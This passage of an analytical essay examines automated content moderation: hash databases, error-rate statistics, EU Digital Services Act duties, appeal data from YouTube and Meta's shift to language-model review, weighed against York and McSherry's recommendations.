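The document also shows that nearly half of the advertisers in the region who appealed against the closure of their accounts had lost them by mistake. A separate internal study from 2020, on Facebook's handling of Arabic dialects, warned that the company "barely" had enough content to train and maintain its Arabic classifier.

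### Farid's case and the harm of missed posts

Hany Farid, the co-developer of PhotoDNA, thought companies were doing too little. In 2016 he and the Counter Extremism Project, an advocacy group, announced a tool that extended hash-matching to extremist video and audio. Farid argued that companies faced no technical obstacle and had made a business or policy decision. Science Friday made the same complaint when describing a segment that featured York, writing that Silicon Valley had a way to curb terrorist messaging but "just won't use it".

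Farid's proposal avoids much of York's criticism of classifiers because people decide once that a beheading video is propaganda, and the software only has to recognise it again. Its remaining weakness is that a journalist may repost the same file for a different reason. For the most extreme material, a company might reasonably accept that weakness, particularly if the journalist can publish the story without the full video.

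Leaving material up can do serious harm. The United Nations said that Facebook posts played a "determining role" in the 2017 attacks on Myanmar's Rohingya minority. POLITICO's *Islamic extremists sidestep Facebook's content police* found photographs of beheadings and videos of suicide bombings that Facebook groups had shared for months. A departing Facebook data scientist estimated that the company removed less than 5 percent of the hate speech on the platform. An internal study quoted in Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* put the figure for Afghanistan at 0.23 percent. Facebook preferred to measure how much hate speech people saw, which it said had fallen by half in the nine months to June 2021.

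These failures do not show that Facebook needed more of the same automation. Its systems missed most hate speech and flagged harmless Arabic posts, and a shortage of labelled data and local knowledge contributed to both problems. The departing data scientist doubted that AI could help much and told the company to hire more people. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Facebook's Content Moderation Failures in Ethiopia* likewise recommended investing in local moderation rather than relying on global AI systems.

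People are not a reliable standard either. ProPublica analysed more than 900 posts submitted by readers and found that Facebook's reviewers often decided similar cases differently. A classifier tends to give the same post the same score every time, but that score can be wrong.

### Can language models do better?

In 2017 Cope, York and Gillula wrote that AI struggled to capture the meaning of children's books, which was fair then but is now out of date. A current language model can usually recognise Nasrallah's name, explain what a Pride flag means and assess whether a post that combines them is satire. It can also read a written exception for breast cancer awareness. These abilities are the best reason to think that some of York's older criticisms will weaken.

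Tests from 2025 were less encouraging. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people through seven systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The systems gave markedly different hate speech scores to identical sentences. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, not all of which used language models. The services missed coded hate speech but flagged counterspeech and slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. Both studies used English, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would handle Moroccan Arabic today.

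York and McSherry partly revised this view in a July 2026 post for EFF. They accepted that training could make models "more precise, accurate, and dynamic" and so reduce wrongful removals, though they thought it too early to say whether it would. In the illustrative example, a model that made a tenth as many false alarms would raise precision from 9 to 49 percent before human review, but about half of the posts it flagged would still be lawful.

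## Outside audits, human review and appeals

Even if language models make fewer mistakes, people outside the companies will struggle to confirm it. Al Jaloud and colleagues complained in 2019 that no major social media company published its error rate. They also said that companies had refused to show civil society groups and governments their training data, and that there had "never been any sort of third-party audit" of the technology.

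Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A terrorist group with a copy of the classifier could test which edits get a video past it, and releasing the training data would spread propaganda. Publishing an error rate carries neither risk, and an auditor could measure it without knowing how the classifier works. Independent reviewers with a random sample of 1,000 removed posts could estimate the share of wrongful removals to within about three percentage points. They would need a separate sample for each language, and only the company has the removed posts.

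### Who checks the shared database?

The hash database that companies share through GIFCT makes this problem worse, because one company's mistake can lead other members to remove the same video. Some smaller members joined because they could not afford to build their own database, so they are probably the least able to recheck entries in the shared one.

Al Jaloud and colleagues objected that GIFCT did not share the database with human rights groups and that nobody outside the industry oversaw it. They contrasted it with the databases of child sexual abuse imagery, which law enforcement oversees. The comparison is limited because the law defines that imagery fairly clearly, whereas governments disagree about what counts as terrorism. Police oversight of a terrorism database might well lead to more removals. People who document wars would be better able to spot the mistakes York worries about,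 but they would need to see the files, because a hash does not show what is in a video.

GIFCT has since become a separate non-profit organisation and publishes transparency reports. But no one can tell from the number of hashes it holds whether the hashed files were propaganda.

### Why 99.5 percent is not an accuracy figure

Facebook reported that, of the terrorist content it removed in the third quarter of 2018, it had found 99.5 percent before any user reported it. York and McSherry recall that Mark Zuckerberg gave the US Senate a similar figure of 99 percent for ISIS and al-Qaeda content that year.

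This is a proactive rate, the share of removed posts that the platform found before users reported them. Suppose Facebook removes 1,000 posts, 995 found by its software and five reported by users. The proactive rate is 99.5 percent whether all 1,000 were propaganda or 700 of them were news reports. The rate also doesn't count propaganda that Facebook missed.

More mistakes can even raise the figure. If the software flags another 1,000 lawful posts and Facebook removes them all, the proactive rate rises to 99.75 percent. The rate does show that Facebook seldom waited for a user to complain, which matters to anyone who wants propaganda removed quickly.

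### What European law now requires

The 2019 statement about audits is out of date because the European Union's Digital Services Act now requires much of what Al Jaloud and colleagues found missing. The act has applied since August 2023 to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Articles | What the platform must do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 42 | Publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of its automated moderation | The breakdown by language covers only official EU languages |
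| 17 | Give the user reasons for a restriction and disclose any use of automation | The public database of these reasons does not include the posts |
| 20 | Decide complaints under qualified staff, "not solely on the basis of automated means" | Staff must supervise, but need not decide every case themselves |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year (largest platforms only) | The audit tests compliance with the Act, which sets no maximum error rate |
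| 40 | Give approved researchers access to internal data (largest platforms only) | The research must concern risks within the EU |

The first audit reports came out in late 2024, so third parties now examine how these companies moderate posts. The language rule leaves a serious gap for York's purposes, because Arabic and Kiswahili are not official EU languages and a platform can comply fully without publishing a separate error rate for either. The Act also does not specify how to measure errors. A company that counted only the removals it reversed on appeal would miss every mistake that nobody challenged. The audit duty applies to platforms, so it does not directly cover the GIFCT database.

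Companies have also been slow to comply. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data. It also found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users support their appeals with explanations or evidence. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, 120 million euros, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

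Approved researchers have been able to request internal data since 29 October 2025. This right is more useful than access to public data, which would not reveal wrongful removals because a removed post is no longer public. Researchers could eventually use internal data to calculate the independent error rates that York and her co-authors wanted in 2019.

### From a ban to conditions

York's demands have softened as automation has spread. In 2017 Cope, York and Gillula wrote for EFF that companies should not use AI to censor users until they could publicly demonstrate that it reliably recognised satire, commentary, news reporting and counterspeech. They did not say how reliable the AI had to be. Facebook's human moderators might also have failed this test, since they had just banned a journalist over the Nasrallah picture.

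The Santa Clara Principles called for procedures rather than proof. EFF, three other organisations and four academics wrote them after a workshop in Santa Clara, California, on 2 February 2018, and published them on 7 May. York and McSherry's July 2026 post wrongly dates the first version to 2020. By August 2020, *Reassessing the Santa Clara Principles* (Raicu, 2020) was already inviting suggestions for a revision.

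Raicu, Suzor and colleagues (2018), in *Santa Clara Principles 1.0*, set out three demands:

- **Numbers:** how many posts and accounts the company flagged and how many it removed or suspended, by rule, format, location and source of the flag.
- **Notice:** which post the company removed, which rule it broke, how the company detected it and how to appeal.
- **Appeal:** review by a person who took no part in the first decision, with a chance to submit new information and an explanation of the result.

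The numbers required by the Santa Clara Principles do not include reversed decisions or error rates, so a company could have met every demand and still kept its accuracy secret. Twelve platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, endorsed the Principles, but very few companies fully met them, according to the history on the Principles' own site.

York and McSherry went further in their 2019 post for EFF, writing that, except in emergencies, a company should notify the user and allow an appeal before it takes a post down, and should leave the post up until the appeal is decided. This would have kept much of the Syrian footage online in 2017, at least where the uploader was alive and able to respond. It would also let a recruiter keep a propaganda video up during the appeal. The exception for emergencies would cover a case like the Christchurch video, but companies would decide what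 counted as an emergency.

In an April 2020 post for EFF, York and her co-author asked platforms to keep the automation they had added during the pandemic temporary and transparent, make its decisions easy to appeal, and commit publicly to restoring and expanding human review afterwards. They credited YouTube and Twitter with softening their penalties. Twitter, for example, had promised not to ban accounts permanently based on automation alone.

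The revised Santa Clara Principles of 2021 allow automated removal, with or without human review, if there is "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy" of the process. This standard is weaker than the public proof demanded in 2017, because a company could meet it using its own private tests. York's acceptance of automation in July 2026 was therefore less abrupt than it looks.

### YouTube without its reviewers

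The pandemic was also a rare test of human review. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube explained that it had chosen to accept more mistakes by letting software remove more videos, rather than remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check.

YouTube published the results for April to June 2020, the first full quarter under this system. The table combines them with totals from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* and Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020).

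| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Share of removals reversed | 0.7% | 1.4% |

YouTube wrote that removals had more than doubled, but by these totals they rose 87 percent. Removals for suspected violent extremism or harm to children more than tripled, because YouTube accepted lower accuracy in those areas than in others.

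People are more likely to appeal when they think the company is wrong, so the success of half the appeals doesn't show that half of the 11.4 million removals were errors. The 1.4 percent is closer to a minimum, because it leaves out wrongful removals that nobody appealed. YouTube had also stopped issuing strikes for most videos it removed without human review, which gave uploaders less reason to appeal.

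The same post suggests that the real number was much higher. In a normal quarter, according to YouTube, its reviewers find that millions of videos flagged by the software break no rules. Some of those videos would have scored too low for automatic removal in 2020, but YouTube restored only 161,000 videos on appeal that spring, far fewer than reviewers usually clear before removal. These figures from YouTube itself are some of the best evidence for York's view that human review matters.

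The test does not show how accurate the software could have been, because YouTube loosened its standards while it reduced human review. Human reviewers also made mistakes, since one in four appeals had succeeded in the previous quarter, when they were working most of the time. By September, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back.

### How far companies have replaced reviewers

Other companies have since made reduced human review permanent. TikTok said in August 2025, while planning to cut hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain, that it used automation to take down over 85 percent of the posts it removed. YouTube still promises in Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* that a trained reviewer will check any video a user flags before the company acts on it, but that promise does not cover videos its software finds.

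In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use advanced AI systems for more of its enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. It said people would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. It did not promise that a person would decide every appeal about an individual post.

By June, language models had replaced half of Meta's requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Meta aimed to raise this to 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026) also reports that half had been replaced, but the headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, overstates the plan, because automating 90% of some kinds of tasks does not mean replacing 90% of staff.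 These are the most recent figures available.

Meta justifies the change by saying that the models are better. In its internal tests, it said, they made 13 percent fewer errors than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. If reviewers got one decision in ten wrong, the models would get about one in eleven or twelve wrong, a modest improvement. For sexual solicitation, Meta reported more than 60 percent fewer mistakes. It also said that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas its earlier ones covered about 80 languages.

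An average could hide poor results in Moroccan Arabic, and a system can cover a language without moderating it well. Meta has told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so results with one may not apply to the other. Some employees complained that Meta was moving too fast, that the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts, and that Meta lacked good measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects this criticism.

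### The eight recommendations

York and McSherry published their conditions in July 2026, a few weeks after these reports. The first, that automation should help human moderators and not replace them, conflicts with Meta's plan. They would let software flag posts and decide which ones reviewers see first, while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. Under the fourth, users should be able to explain a post's context when they appeal, and a human moderator should decide the appeal promptly. This is stricter than the Digital Services Act, which requires only that qualified staff supervise the decision. But York and McSherry no longer ask companies to hear the appeal before removing the post.

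Four recommendations concern what companies should examine and disclose. The second is that they be open about when and how they use automation. The third is for regular bias audits, with particular attention to low-resource languages, marginalised communities and conflict zones. The fifth is that they assess how their moderation affects human rights and publish the results, and the sixth is that they audit their contractors against the same standards.

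In 2019, York and her co-authors objected that no third party had audited the technology. The eight recommendations are weaker than that complaint would suggest, because the third lets companies audit themselves and none explicitly requires them to publish error rates. European law already requires more on both points. If companies followed them, the recommendations would do more than that law for Arabic and Kiswahili speakers.

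The last two address governments. The seventh opposes laws that require automated moderation, whether explicitly or in effect. *Automation in Moderation* (Bloch-Wehba, 2020) explains how a law can require it in effect. Germany and Australia made platforms remove unlawful material quickly, in some cases within 24 hours, but let them choose the method. A company that is penalized for leaving unlawful posts up, but not for removing lawful ones, will tend to remove too much. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content gives platforms one hour to obey a removal order but bars authorities from requiring them to use automated tools.

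The eighth recommendation is that policymakers should not dictate technical or design choices to favour or disfavour particular expression. The Digital Services Act's rules on giving reasons, handling complaints and conducting audits seem compatible with this, because they apply whatever the post is about.

### Can human review and appeals fix the problem?

Reviewing content harms the people who do it. Gerrard (2020), in *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum*, cites research that found post-traumatic stress disorder among reviewers, and notes that Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to current and former moderators. York and McSherry accept that automation can spare reviewers some of this harm, but point out that the people who label training data see similar material.

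Their first recommendation only partly resolves the difficulty. The cases that most need a person's judgement, such as footage of a massacre, are often the most disturbing to watch. Meta plans to use software for repetitive reviews of graphic content, which it considers better suited to the work. A company could reduce the harm to reviewers by using people mainly for appeals. In spring 2020, YouTube removed about 35 videos for every appeal it received.

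That ratio also shows how few mistakes appeals can correct. Users challenged fewer than 3 percent of YouTube's removals that quarter. Some of the unchallenged removals were surely justified, but other uploaders may not have known how to appeal or thought it worthwhile, and some people who film wars can't appeal because they are dead or in prison.

The legal scholar evelyn douek raises a more basic objection in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), arguing that regulators and scholars wrongly picture moderation as a kind of court that applies rules to one post at a time and corrects its mistakes on appeal. The decisions that matter most come earlier. If a classifier treats "Allah Akbar" as a sign of extremism, a successful appeal restores one comment while the classifier goes on hiding others. Douek wants regulation to target those earlier choices, which would include what data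 a company trains on and where it sets the threshold. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes this as learning from administrative law instead of judicial process.

York and McSherry conceded part of this objection in 2019, when they called the right to appeal a way of reducing harm but "not an adequate remedy". Their 2026 proposals for audits and impact assessments also address the system as a whole, so the objection applies mainly to the fourth recommendation. Appeals can still be useful, because a lower average error rate does not help a journalist whose video has already been removed, and a company can use successful appeals to correct its software. Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' decisions in appeals.

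But those decisions are a biased sample because they come only from people who knew how to complain and did. To find the other mistakes, a company would have to let independent reviewers check a random sample of removals that nobody had appealed, with enough from each language to compare languages.
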